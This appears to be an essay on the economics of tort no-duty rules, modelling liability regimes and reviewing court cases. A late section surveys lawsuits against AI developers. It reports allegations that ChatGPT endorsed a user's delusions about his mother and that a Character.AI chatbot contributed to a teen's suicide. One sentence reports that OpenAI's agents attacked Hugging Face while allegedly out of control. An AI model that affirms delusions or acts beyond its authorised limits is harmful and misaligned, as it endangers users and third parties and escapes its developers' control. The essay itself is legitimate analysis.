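He thinks negligence also suits people who put each other at similar risk, as drivers do. He imagines two firms that each cause the other a dollar of harm a month. If they merged, there would be no point in making the two halves pay each other, so he concludes that strict liability would not change how much the firms do. But unlike two separate firms, a merged firm would weigh both harms when deciding how much to do.

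Shavell's example of farmers who burn off underbrush shows a further problem. Suppose each farmer loses $500 a year to fires that spread from other farms, and the fires would stop spreading if every farmer took a precaution costing $100 a year. If courts cannot tell who took the precaution, no farmer takes it under negligence, but under strict liability they all do and each is $400 a year better off.

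### Lions in zoos and back gardens

Hylton's best illustration is a lion kept in a garden, which puts the neighbours at risk and gives them little in return, apart from the novelty of seeing a lion up close. The law makes the owner strictly liable, however strong the cage. Yet some American courts have applied only negligence to zoos, where a dangerous animal can also escape. Hylton attributes this to the substantial benefits that zoos offer the public.

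However, the comparison supports only half of the theory. Because the zoo benefits the public, courts apply negligence to it instead of strict liability, but it must still take reasonable care, such as locking the cages. To show that courts subsidise useful activities by exempting them from the duty of care, Hylton needs cases where courts require no care at all.

Hylton relies mainly on rescue. In *Eckert v. Long Island Railroad* (1871), a man ran onto the tracks and threw a child clear of a train, which then hit and killed him. The railroad argued that he had been careless of his own safety, but the court held that this would defeat the claim only if he had been rash or reckless. Hylton reads this as a subsidy for rescue. But the rescuer was the victim, so relaxing his duty to look after himself kept a claim alive against the careless railroad. A no-duty rule for injurers relaxes the injurer's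 duty and so defeats the victim's claim. Hylton also accepts that rescuers hardly ever think about compensation, but replies that it is enough for courts to recognise the social value of rescue. That explains the judges' decisions better than it explains anyone's incentives.

His other examples are closer. A football player has no duty to take care to avoid injuring an opponent, and a lawyer has no duty to avoid causing the other side unnecessary harm in a lawsuit. In both cases society wants people to be aggressive, and a duty of care would discourage that. Most precautions, such as keeping a delivery van's brakes in good condition, don't conflict with the purpose of the activity in this way.

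Stein (2017), in *The Domain of Torts*, also focuses on the type of benefit but reaches a different result. He argues that courts treat an activity differently depending on whether its benefits are purely private or also extend to society. He imagines a man whose bouncy house blows away and causes $2,000 of damage to a neighbour's porch. The expected harm was only $20, since such accidents happen about one time in a hundred, and the children's fun was worth far more. Stein says a court would still make the man pay if bouncy houses were unusual in the area, because the fun was purely private.

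By contrast, when a briefcase falls from an overhead compartment and injures an airline passenger, Stein expects the court to ask whether safer compartments would have been worth the cost, because air travel benefits the public. That is Hand's test, so the airline still owes a duty of care. On Stein's account, the law usually takes account of a public benefit through this cost-benefit test for negligence, although courts reduce damages, and the law sometimes grants complete immunity, when liability would discourage a socially beneficial activity.

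### Adding an external benefit to the deliveries

Suppose each delivery also brings a benefit of b to people who neither order nor pay for it, perhaps because the vans warn other drivers about icy roads. The benefit is the same whether or not the firm takes care. The firm receives none of it, so it makes the same number of trips as before: six under strict liability, ten under negligence and twelve under no duty. Assume, as in the original table, that either everyone the vans harm can sue or nobody can. The net social gains become:

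- strict liability: 18 + 6b
- negligence: 10 + 10b
- no duty: 12b − 36

Strict liability is best when b is below 2, negligence is best when b is between 2 and 23, and no duty is best only when b is above 23. The table compares all three with the best possible outcome, in which the firm takes care and makes every trip whose total benefit exceeds its social cost of 6.

| External benefit per trip (b) | Best number of trips | Best possible net gain | Strict liability | Negligence | No duty |
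|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | **18** | 10 | −36 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | **30** | **30** | −12 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 42 | **50** | 12 |
| 10 | 12 | 120 | 78 | **110** | 84 |
| 23 | 12 | 276 | 156 | **240** | **240** |
| 30 | 12 | 360 | 198 | 310 | **324** |

Hylton's case for negligence works well here, because negligence gives the best possible outcome when b is 4, equal to the harm that remains after due care.

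His case for no duty is weaker. Once b exceeds 5.5, all twelve trips are worth making, and a no-duty rule produces all twelve. But the firm makes them without care, which leaves society 36 short of the best outcome however large b is. The rule subsidises the firm by saving it 2 a trip in care, and this leads to only two more trips. Those two are worth 2 to the firm and 2b to outsiders, and they cause harm of 18. Dropping care on the other ten trips costs society 30, as in the original example. For society to gain from the subsidy, the two extra trips must therefore benefit outsiders by more than 46 in total, or 23 each, which is twice the 11.5 that the firm's most valuable trip is worth to it.

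Hylton's analysis leaves out most of this cost. His diagram lowers the actor's private costs to reflect the money saved on care, but keeps the curve for costs to society unchanged, as if dropping care caused no extra harm.

The threshold of 23 would fall to 8 if a careless trip caused harm of 6.5 instead of 9, though care would still be only just worth taking. With the original harm, it would fall to 11 if there were eight further possible trips worth 1 each to the firm, because the subsidy would then produce more activity. A no-duty rule therefore works best as a subsidy when care achieves little and a small saving leads to a lot more activity. Anyone who wanted to exempt the makers of foundation models because of their benefits to outsiders would have to show that both conditions hold and how large the benefits are.

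The size of the subsidy is also arbitrary. It equals the cost of care, so the firm gets 2 a trip whether outsiders gain 1 or 100, and the largest subsidies go to activities where care is expensive. The subsidy also comes at the victims' expense. When b is 23, replacing negligence with no duty makes the firm better off by 22, the outsiders who benefit from the trips better off by 46, and the victims worse off by 68.

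### Paying for the benefit directly

In his 2018 article, Shavell considers the objection that strict liability discourages activities with external benefits. His example is a firm whose blasting causes expected harm of $5,000 a job and brings outsiders benefits of $1,000, such as local employment. The firm should therefore pay $4,000 a job. It pays $1,000 too much under strict liability and, if it takes due care, $4,000 too little under negligence. Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and paying the firm a subsidy of $1,000 a job.

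He was comparing strict liability with negligence, but the argument is even stronger against a no-duty rule, which also removes the incentive to take care. In the delivery example, a subsidy of b per trip reduces the firm's cost under strict liability to 6 − b with care and 9 − b without it. The firm takes care because doing so is always 3 cheaper, and it makes every trip that is worth more to it than 6 − b, which means every trip whose total benefit exceeds 6. This matches the "best possible" column of the table at every value of b. At a benefit of 23, the result is 36 better than under either negligence or no duty.

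A negligence rule with a subsidy of b − 4 a trip, which becomes a tax when b is below 4, would also lead to the best outcome in the example. But the government would have to estimate the remaining harm as well as the benefit, and firms would still neglect any precautions that courts cannot observe.

One reply is that the right subsidy may never exist. Well-aimed subsidies are hard to design, because someone has to measure benefits that have no price and decide which firms qualify, and legislatures rarely enact them. A judge deciding an injury claim cannot create a subsidy and can only choose between liability rules.

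This is a fair objection to relying on subsidies, but it gives little support to no-duty rules. Without a subsidy, negligence is still the best of the three rules for every b from 2 to 23, and a court that can't measure b can't tell whether it is above 23. Wrongly denying a duty can also do more harm than wrongly keeping negligence. If a court denies a duty and b turns out to be 4, society is 38 worse off than under negligence. If it keeps negligence and b turns out to be 30, society is 14 worse off than with no duty.

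### Protecting property and leaving risks to contract

Hylton gives two other reasons for no-duty rules, and neither depends on external benefits.

The first purpose of no-duty rules is to support property rights. A landowner has no duty to warn trespassers about quicksand on his land, though he may not set traps for them or injure them deliberately. Hylton sees this as part of the right to keep people out. Someone who wants to cross the land, or wants it made safe, can bargain with the owner. If the owner had to protect people who enter without asking, he would have to spend his own money, possibly a great deal, since they can come from any direction.

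A no-duty rule for trespassers can be harsh. In *Gladon v. Greater Cleveland Regional Transit Authority* (1996), attackers beat a man waiting for a train and left him with his leg across a rail, where a train severely injured him. The Ohio court classed him as a trespasser and held that the railroad had no duty to discover him and avoid hitting him. Hylton accepts that the man deserved sympathy, but thinks the rule should be judged by more typical trespassers, such as people who run along the tracks for fun. This argument relies on trespassers being able to stay off the tracks, so it doesn't extend to people hit by a delivery van in the street, who have no similar choice.

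The other reason is that the two sides can sometimes deal with the risk by contract. A tenant usually knows the state of his flat at least as well as the landlord does, and he can offer less rent if it is dangerous or more if the landlord repairs it. Hylton argues that a duty to inspect would only interfere with such bargains, so he defends the traditional rule that landlords do not have to look for hidden defects inside a tenant's home.

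The argument fails for shared stairs and hallways. Suppose a guard costs $1,200 a week and three tenants would each pay up to $700 for one. The guard is worth $2,100 to them together, but each has a reason to understate how much he values the guard and let the others pay. Landlords do owe a duty of care in these areas.

It also fails when one side doesn't know about the risk. *Tort Duties of Landowners* (Hylton 2009) considers a repairman who visits houses where hidden defects cause him an expected $1 of injury per visit. He doesn't know about the defects, so he charges $1 too little and householders call him out too often. Making householders pay for his injuries corrects the price. As with the delivery firm's customers, contracts work well only when people know the risk, and strangers have no contract.

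Hylton also uses contracts to explain why courts often deny recovery for purely financial losses. If a supplier had to cover its customers' lost profits, it would have to charge everyone enough to cover the average loss. Customers with little to lose would leave, the average loss among the rest would rise, and the supplier would have to raise its price again. He applies this to a waterworks company that charged a city $42.50 a year for each fire hydrant and could not have covered the city's fire losses at that price. The argument makes sense for customers, and perhaps for taxpayers who pay through the city, but it does not explain why a shop should be unable to sue a van driver it has no dealings with.

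### When one person's loss is another's gain

The more common economic argument does apply to the shop. Suppose a van crash closes a street for a day. A bakery there loses 100 in sales but saves 40 on ingredients, so its loss is 60. Its customers go to a bakery around the corner, which sells an extra 100 of bread, spends an extra 40 on ingredients and gains 60. Society's only loss is the longer walk. If the van driver had to pay the first bakery 60, he would be paying for a loss that the second bakery's gain offsets.

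Economists call a loss like the bakery's a pure economic loss, because it does not follow from injury to the bakery's owner or damage to his property. The lawyer and economist William Bishop put the transfer argument at the centre of the debate in 1982. Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, called Bishop's article important but said its many qualifications sometimes made the basic argument very unclear. Parisi, Palmer and Bussani (2005), in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*, state more simply that tort law should compensate economic loss only to the extent that society has lost something too.

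This can reverse the earlier results for the delivery firm. When the shops could not sue, strict liability led the firm to make nine careless trips, with a net social loss of 13.5. That calculation treated every loss to the shops as a loss to society. If rivals gained everything the shops lost, the only social harm from a careless trip would be the 3 suffered by people hit by the vans. Care would cost 2 and prevent 1 of social harm. Nine careless trips would then be the best outcome, with a net gain of 40.5. Letting the shops sue for their full losses would make the firm take care and cut its trips to six, reducing the net gain to 30.

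But the exclusion does better only if at least three-quarters of the shops' losses are transfers. If half the losses are transfers, strict liability produces a net gain of 13.5 when the shops cannot sue and 24 when they can recover in full. Making the firm pay only for the half that is not a transfer would raise the net gain slightly, to 24.5.

The argument therefore depends on how much of the loss is a transfer. *The core of pure economic loss* (2007) argues that most cases involve a social loss, because accidents often leave valuable resources idle for a time. In the bakery example, the first shop's ovens and staff may have nothing to do, and if it had already baked the day's bread, the 40 spent on ingredients is wasted. The rival can serve the extra customers only if it has spare capacity, which also costs money. The article treats that capacity as a precaution because it reduces the harm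 from accidents. It adds that even when there is no social loss, a victim should sometimes recover because somebody has already paid for protection against the loss.

Dari Mattiacci (2003), in *The Economics Of Pure Economic Loss And The Internalisation Of Multiple Externalities*, connects the argument with external benefits. On this view, the van driver harms the first bakery but also gives the second a benefit that nobody pays him for. Not making him pay for the first bakery's loss roughly credits him for the second's gain. The credit is accurate only when the gain and the loss are close in size.

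The legal category doesn't match this distinction well. Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, compare two employees who each lose a month's wages. One was injured by, say, a careless driver, and he can sue for the wages. The other lost his wages because somebody carelessly destroyed his workplace, and under the usual rule he gets nothing. The lost wages are the same, and so is the lost work if neither employee can do anything else that month. Gómez and Ruiz argue that the exclusion makes sense in some kinds of case but not in others, and that the label "economic loss" hides the difference.

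The transfer argument works best when an accident disrupts a few businesses and their competitors can easily take over. If one online shop's website fails for a day, most of its customers can buy elsewhere. But if a payment network fails across a whole country, other shops cannot take orders either, and workers and warehouses stand idle. An accident that disrupts more businesses leaves fewer to pick up the lost trade, so the argument is usually weakest for the largest economic losses. It does not cover deaths, injuries or destroyed property, because nobody else gains what the victim loses.

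## How courts have used no-duty rulings

Judges who refuse to recognise a duty have to give reasons, so their opinions show which arguments for no-duty rules courts rely on. In the leading cases, they rely mostly on Cardozo's fear of unlimited claims. Judges seldom give the reason Hylton's theory would suggest, that they are subsidising a useful activity, though some worry that liability would close down services the public needs.

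The opinions cannot show what companies did afterwards. A court that dismisses a claim against a power company does not later check whether the company spends less on maintenance. Courts also often decide duty before trial, when they must assume the claimant's story is true and have little evidence about what a duty would cost.

### A blackout and a gas leak

On 13 July 1977 Con Edison's power system failed, and most of New York City went dark for about a day. Julius Strauss, who was 77, had no running water because his apartment building used an electric pump. On the second day he went down to the basement for water and fell on the dark stairs.

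In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (1985), the New York Court of Appeals held that Con Edison owed no duty to Strauss, a tenant who fell on the shared stairs of his building during a blackout. Strauss bought the electricity for his apartment from Con Edison, but his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs. The blackout had affected millions of people, and Judge Kaye thought the court had to keep liability within controllable limits, so she used the contract to limit it. Strauss could sue his landlord, but he could have sued Con Edison only if he had fallen in his own apartment.

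Customers could sue Con Edison for gross negligence, though its terms of service excluded claims for ordinary negligence. A grocery chain had already won damages for spoiled food and lost sales after a jury found the company grossly negligent. Another tenant, Nicholas Longo, fell down the steps of his building on the night of the blackout and won $78,138.27 at trial. In *Longo v. New York City Educational Construction Fund*, the New York Appellate Division overturned the award because of the Strauss ruling.

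Two judges dissented in Strauss's case. Judge Meyer objected that the majority had assumed, without asking Con Edison for evidence, that wider liability would crush the company. A dissent in the court below, also reported as *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, argued that Con Edison could have prevented the blackout fairly easily, so a duty would not require it to do the impossible.

Con Edison could not have prevented a blackout for its customers alone, so running the grid carefully was a shared precaution. The ruling did not change the standard of care. The jury in the grocery case had judged how the company ran the whole system, regardless of who had a contract with it. The closest version of the model is therefore the one in which the court counts harm to everyone when it sets the standard of care, but a careless firm pays only for preventable harm to covered victims. In that version, the delivery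 firm stops taking care. Con Edison's incentives, however, depended on whether its customers' likely claims exceeded the cost of preventing a blackout, and the judges had no figures for either.

If prevention was as cheap as the dissent in the lower court suggested, the customers' claims may well have given Con Edison enough reason to take care. It was still grossly negligent. But much of the evidence against it concerned an operator's mistakes on the night of the blackout, which more liability might not have prevented.

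In the California case, the loss was economic. A well at a gas storage site near Porter Ranch, on the edge of Los Angeles, leaked from October 2015 to February 2016, and about 15,000 residents left their homes. According to FindLaw's *Court: No Duty to Businesses for Economic Loss From Gas Leak*, the gas company paid residents' relocation costs and some of their other claims but refused to pay local businesses. Those businesses, which included a camera shop, a podiatrist and a day care centre, said the evacuation had crippled them.

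In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses had no negligence claim for purely economic losses suffered merely from being near an industrial accident. Justice Cuéllar wrote that compensating such losses would create "intractable line-drawing problems". If a nearby camera shop could sue for lost customers, its suppliers might want to sue for lost orders, and a restaurant in the next suburb might want to sue too.

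One judge in the California Court of Appeal's *S. Cal. Gas Co. v. Superior Court of L. A. Cnty* had thought courts could draw a line between businesses that could sue and those that could not. He cited a 1974 federal case that let commercial fishermen, but not other businesses, sue over an oil spill near Santa Barbara. He argued that the day care centre might be in a similar position because it depended so heavily on people who lived or worked nearby. He complained that the majority had used "a meat axe" on a question that needed a scalpel. His approach would still leave hard cases, since most shops in a suburb depend on people who live there.

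The businesses accused the company of removing safety valves from its wells or failing to install them. Valves would have protected residents and shops alike, and the residents kept their claims for injury and property damage. In 2021 the company agreed to pay up to $1.8 billion to settle with more than 35,000 people. If it had expected claims on that scale, it would have had ample reason to fit valves even though the shops could not sue. In the model, barring claims like the shops' reduces care little or not at all under any of the liability rules. Under negligence, it also doesn't affect how much gas the company stores.

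Some of the shops' losses were presumably also transfers, since families who moved out still bought food and day care elsewhere. That is arguably a better reason for the ruling than the difficulty of drawing a line, but it supports denying recovery for only part of the losses, and the businesses recovered nothing.

### A virus brought home from work

In both of those cases, the court could identify a large group of people who kept their claims. Such a group is harder to identify in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.* (2023), where the California Supreme Court considered whether employers owe their workers' families a duty to prevent the spread of COVID-19.

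Robert Kuciemba worked on a San Francisco building site in 2020. He and his wife Corby alleged that his employer brought in workers who might have been exposed to COVID-19 at another site, without taking the precautions that a local health order required. He caught the virus and infected her, and she spent weeks in hospital.

The court agreed that this kind of harm was foreseeable but refused to impose a duty, which it said would put "an intolerable burden on employers and society". The possible claimants included everyone who lived with a worker. Their claims would be hard to prove because people could also catch the virus in shops or on buses, and the same uncertainty would make weak claims hard to dismiss early. The court thought so much liability could destroy businesses and end some essential public services.

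The same court had reached the opposite result in 2016, when it let household members sue over asbestos that workers brought home on their clothes. Asbestos comes from fewer workplaces, and the employer has much more control over whether it leaves the site.

Workers themselves can claim workers' compensation, which pays benefits whether or not the employer was careless. The employer therefore keeps some reason to provide masks and distancing, which also protect a worker's wife. This is closest to the strict liability column of the model, with workers covered and families excluded. But taking care may save the employer little on workers' claims, because the benefits are limited and most people of working age recovered from the disease.

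Kuciemba comes closest of these rulings to Hylton's idea of a subsidy, because the court openly weighed the public's need for the activity against the injured person's claim. But the court's fear of liability makes little sense under the simple model, where an employer that takes reasonable precautions owes no damages.

The fear makes more sense once lawsuits cost money to defend. Suppose the delivery firm has to spend 3 a trip on lawyers when everyone can sue, even if it is careful. Its cost per trip under negligence rises from 2 to 5, and it cuts its trips from ten to seven. Those seven trips bring in 59.5, cost 14 in care and 21 in legal fees, and cause harm of 28. Society loses 3.5, compared with a gain of 10 when lawsuits were free to defend.

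That is still far better than the loss of 36 with no duty. But when each trip also benefits outsiders, legal costs lower the benefit at which a no-duty rule beats negligence from 23 a trip to 6.5. The court's argument is therefore strongest when the public benefits a lot, claims are expensive to sort out, and careful defendants can't get rid of them quickly. The court had no measurements of any of these, only the experience of the pandemic.

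The ruling may also be temporary, because the court accepted that the balance might be different as the pandemic changed. Horvitz & Levy, a California law firm, pointed out that the court also left open whether an emergency local measure could create a duty to workers' families.

### Whether to do something at all

Strauss, the gas leak case and Kuciemba all concern how someone carried out an activity. Other claimants argue that the defendant should not have carried out the activity at all, or should have done much less of it.

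The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the general principles of American tort law in its Restatements. Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on physical harm, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, but courts can make an exception for a class of cases if they can state a principle or policy that justifies it. Comment f deals with limits on the questions courts are competent to decide. How much of an activity there should be is arguably beyond those limits, for the reasons Shavell gave in 1980.

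*Hamilton v Beretta U.S.A. Corp* (2001) came close to raising this issue. Stephen Fox, who had survived a shooting, and relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers. They argued that the manufacturers supplied shops in states with weak gun laws without trying to stop the guns from reaching criminals elsewhere. They did not claim that the guns were defective. A jury awarded Fox and his mother about $4 million. Nobody had found the gun that injured him, so the trial court made three manufacturers liable in proportion to their market shares.

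A federal appeal court asked the New York Court of Appeals whether state law required gun manufacturers to take care over how their guns were distributed, and it answered no. The court was concerned that any of the thousands of victims of gun violence might sue, and it thought the manufacturers were too remote from the criminals. The claimants had no evidence that particular dealers supplied most of the illegal guns, so the proposed duty would have restricted lawful sales far more widely than the danger justified. An owner injured by a gun that exploded in his hand could still sue its maker, but preventing such explosions doesn't protect people whom criminals shoot. For most of these victims, the ruling removed the claim that could have given manufacturers a reason to control where their guns went.

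The Hamilton court might have reached another result if the claimants had identified a particular sale. The New York Appellate Digest reports that a lower New York court distinguished Hamilton in Williams v. Beemiller because the Williams claimants had connected particular defendants with the criminals. Choosing not to supply a suspicious dealer looks like ordinary care, but deciding how many guns to send to a whole region is closer to deciding how much of an activity to do, which courts are much less willing to judge.

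A drug company can face a claim that it should not have sold a product to anyone. Catherine Lance took the diet drug Redux for several months in 1997. In 2004 her doctors diagnosed a rare lung disease, and she died within a month. Her mother sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, for putting the drug on the market and for failing to withdraw it before January 1997. Wyeth argued that makers of prescription drugs should be liable only for manufacturing errors and inadequate warnings, because a federal regulator decides which drugs are safe enough to sell.

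In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania disagreed, holding that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to take. A month later, in *Owens v. Wyeth* (2014), the same court sent another claim back to be reconsidered under that rule. Both decisions allowed the claimants to try to prove that Redux was such a drug, without deciding whether it was.

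The test is much easier for a court to apply than setting the right amount of activity would be. If a careful delivery caused harm of 10 instead of 4, it would cost society 12, which is more than even the first trip is worth. A judge could then conclude that the firm should make no deliveries at all, without working out whether the sixth or the seventh trip was worthwhile. But such a simple test does nothing about a drug that helps a few patients and harms many others, even if doctors prescribe it far too often. Courts have to deal with that problem through warnings.

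In the English case of *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house in Manchester when a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground and injured her. She sued the club's members. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, found that they had not been negligent. The Daily Star's *Cricket in the Dock* records that the ball travelled 98 yards and that players had hit no more than five or six balls into the road in 28 years.

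All five judges accepted that the club owed its neighbours a duty of care, so they had to consider how great the risk was. Lord Reid thought it was only just small enough to ignore. He would not consider how hard it was to make the ground safer. He said that if the club could not play there without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

Under Lord Reid's approach, the club must stop playing if the risk is substantial, however expensive a higher fence would be and however much the town enjoys its cricket. Hand's test would let the club keep playing if the fence was too expensive. Lord Reid thus treated playing on that particular ground as something that could itself be careless, and he did not need a no-duty rule to reject Miss Stone's claim. The next person hit could still have won by showing that balls now came over more often.

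### A chemical spill in Chicago

The most explicit judicial discussion of activity levels comes from a strict liability case. In January 1979 a tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, began leaking in a railway yard just south of Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours. The railway company that ran the yard spent about $981,000 on the clean-up and sued the chemical's manufacturer, American Cyanamid, which had loaded the car in Louisiana.

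Sykes, a law professor at Stanford, recounts that the trial court held the manufacturer strictly liable for shipping the chemical in bulk through a residential part of Chicago. The court relied on factors from an earlier Restatement, including whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its danger. That factor allows a court to consider the external benefits that interest Hylton.

Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wrote the opinion reversing that decision in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990). Drawing on Shavell's work, he reasoned that strict liability is useful when even careful people can't avoid accidents, because it encourages them to move the activity, change it or do less of it. He doubted that it would help here. Railway lines meet in big cities, so trains that avoided Chicago would have to travel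 further, often over worse track, and might have more accidents. The leak also seemed to have come from somebody's carelessness with the tank car, which negligence law could deal with.

In Shavell's terms, Posner thought that little harm would remain after due care, so the choice of rule would hardly affect the amount of activity. Under his opinion, the railway company could still pursue its negligence claim. Unlike Strauss, the company lost only the easier of two ways to seek compensation.

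Posner decided that avoiding Chicago was probably not worthwhile, but an advantage of strict liability is that the judge doesn't have to decide this. A shipper that pays for every spill can compare the routes itself, using information that no court has, and keep going through Chicago if that is cheaper. Posner's point about carelessness also relies on courts being able to find out who was careless. When nobody can work out how a valve broke, negligence gives the shipper no reason to prevent the break.

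### AI developers and their users

Courts have only begun to rule on whether AI developers owe a duty of care. The best-known decision concerns Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, started using it shortly after he turned 14 and later killed himself. Garcia sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies, in a Florida federal court.

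In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she found Garcia had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk of harm or to take sufficient precautions, in part because the complaint contained many allegations that the companies knew of the danger. Such a duty is fairly easy to allege in Florida, where people whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk generally owe a duty to those inside it. The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

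In this ruling, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and she did not decide whether the companies had been careless or had caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the decision to encourage more suits. He thought they might all eventually fail, or claimants' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The second possibility is the same concern as in Kuciemba. But Character.AI's users had a relationship with the company, so recognising a duty to them does not fully raise Cardozo's problem of an unknown class of claimants.

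### People who never used the chatbot

Suzanne Adams had no such relationship. She was 83 when her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in 2025. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court that December. According to Courthouse News, the bank alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's delusions about his mother. When he said she had tried to poison him through his car's vents, the chatbot allegedly described this as part of an assassination plot.

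Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. Courthouse News reports that OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because of the bank's suit. He refused in April 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he thought the state case would not settle every claim, partly because one suit concerns violence against another person and the other concerns suicide. He was deciding whether the federal case could go ahead, and did not address whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty.

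The two suits fit the model unusually well because the same conversations allegedly led to both deaths. A chatbot that stopped endorsing a user's paranoid beliefs would protect both the user and his mother. Even if courts held that OpenAI owes no duty to non-users like Adams, claims by users' families would give it some reason to make that change. The strength of that incentive would depend on what share of the victims are users.

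The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, involve an account that OpenAI's automated systems flagged in June 2025 for what one complaint calls "gun violence activity and planning". The company closed the account but did not tell the police. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after she killed eight people in February 2026. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the families of seven victims sued in April and that people present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints in September. The claimants say that OpenAI's safety staff recommended calling the police and that the public affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations or politics played any part.

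Reporting a dangerous user mainly protects strangers, and the user is unlikely to sue a developer for failing to report him. Reporting is like the delivery firm clearing crashes quickly, which helped only the shops. If courts ruled that AI developers owe no duty to strangers, negligence law would give developers almost no reason to report anyone.

A duty to report also has drawbacks. If OpenAI were liable for every threat it missed, it might send the police thousands of conversations from people who meant no harm, and users might stop confiding in the chatbot. The California Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in 1976, when it held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. That duty depended on the relationship between therapist and patient, and it is an open question whether a chatbot company has a comparable relationship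 with its users.

OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits by 18 September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In its motion against the first seven suits, the company argued that British Columbia was the better place to hear them. A dismissal for that reason would leave the duty question to a Canadian court, where judges can also refuse a duty on policy grounds such as the risk of unlimited liability.

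Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province has also sued, seeking to make OpenAI pay the costs of the shooting, including a new secondary school. Much of this looks like financial loss resulting from injuries to other people, so the province will have to explain why the reasoning in the gas leak case doesn't apply.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack in a California state court, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control. Because the agents were its own, OpenAI could not easily argue, as the gun manufacturers did, that the harm came from somebody else's choices.

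OpenAI does make that argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose gunman had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports the company's position that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The claimants amended their complaints, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too. No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI developer owes a duty to someone whom a user attacks. The Florida judge may be among the first to do so, and if Florida law governs the claims, the question will be whether the people on campus were inside a foreseeable zone of risk.

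## Laboratory and field studies of liability and behaviour

When judges refuse to impose a duty because liability might ruin a business or close a service, they are predicting how people would react to the threat of being sued. Economists test such predictions by paying students to play injurers and victims in a laboratory, or by comparing what people did before and after a change in the law.

Most of the evidence bears on no-duty rules only indirectly. An ideal test would remove some victims' claims, leave the rest in place, and measure both how carefully injurers acted and how much of the activity they did. The experiments mostly measure only care. The best field study of people losing the right to sue follows the victims, because the injurers had made their safety decisions years earlier.

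### How much care people take without liability

In the simple model, an injurer who faces no liability spends nothing on protecting strangers. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) tested this prediction on 192 students at the University of Jena. The students first earned their stake by doing sums for five minutes, so that they would treat the money as their own, and the two lowest scorers in each session of 32 went home.

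The other 180 students each made decisions as an injurer for up to ten rounds and started each set of five rounds with 40 tokens. Each round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money. Paying one token for a precaution cut the chance to 1%. The three liability rules worked as in Shavell's model, and due care under negligence meant paying for the precaution in that round.

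When the victim stood to lose 30 tokens, the precaution reduced the injurer's expected damages by 1.2 tokens under strict liability and 1.5 under negligence. It cost 1 token, so a student who cared only about money would always buy it under either rule and never without liability.

| | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of rounds with the precaution | 0% | 100% | 100% |
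| Actual share, averaged over students | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Students who almost never took it | 27% | 8% | 10% |
| Students who almost always took it | 20% | 37% | 43% |

The small difference in care between strict liability and negligence could easily be due to chance, but the difference between each of them and no liability probably isn't. The experiment therefore supports the model's prediction that liability increases care, but the increase was 16 to 20 percentage points rather than the predicted 100.

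In the original table for the delivery firm, replacing negligence with no liability turns society's gain of 10 into a loss of 36. Suppose instead that half of all firms took care without liability and 70% took care under negligence. The average result would then be a loss of 13 without liability and a gain of about 8 under negligence, so removing liability would leave society worse off by about 21 instead of 46.

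There are good reasons not to apply the students' 50% to companies. The precaution cost only about 17 euro cents, and the possible victim was sitting in the same room. Angelova and colleagues also asked the students how selfish they were. Without liability, those who called themselves selfish bought the precaution less often, but this link disappeared under either liability rule. Liability seems to have changed mainly the selfish students' behaviour. A company whose managers answer to shareholders probably behaves more like those students, at least when a precaution costs millions.

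The equal performance of the two rules is also less settled than the table suggests. *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) compared strict liability and negligence in an earlier experiment where subjects could choose from a range of levels of care. Angelova and colleagues report that, over 35 periods, subjects under negligence stuck closely to the required level of care as long as it was at or not far above the efficient level. Under strict liability, subjects spent too much on care at first and too little by the end.

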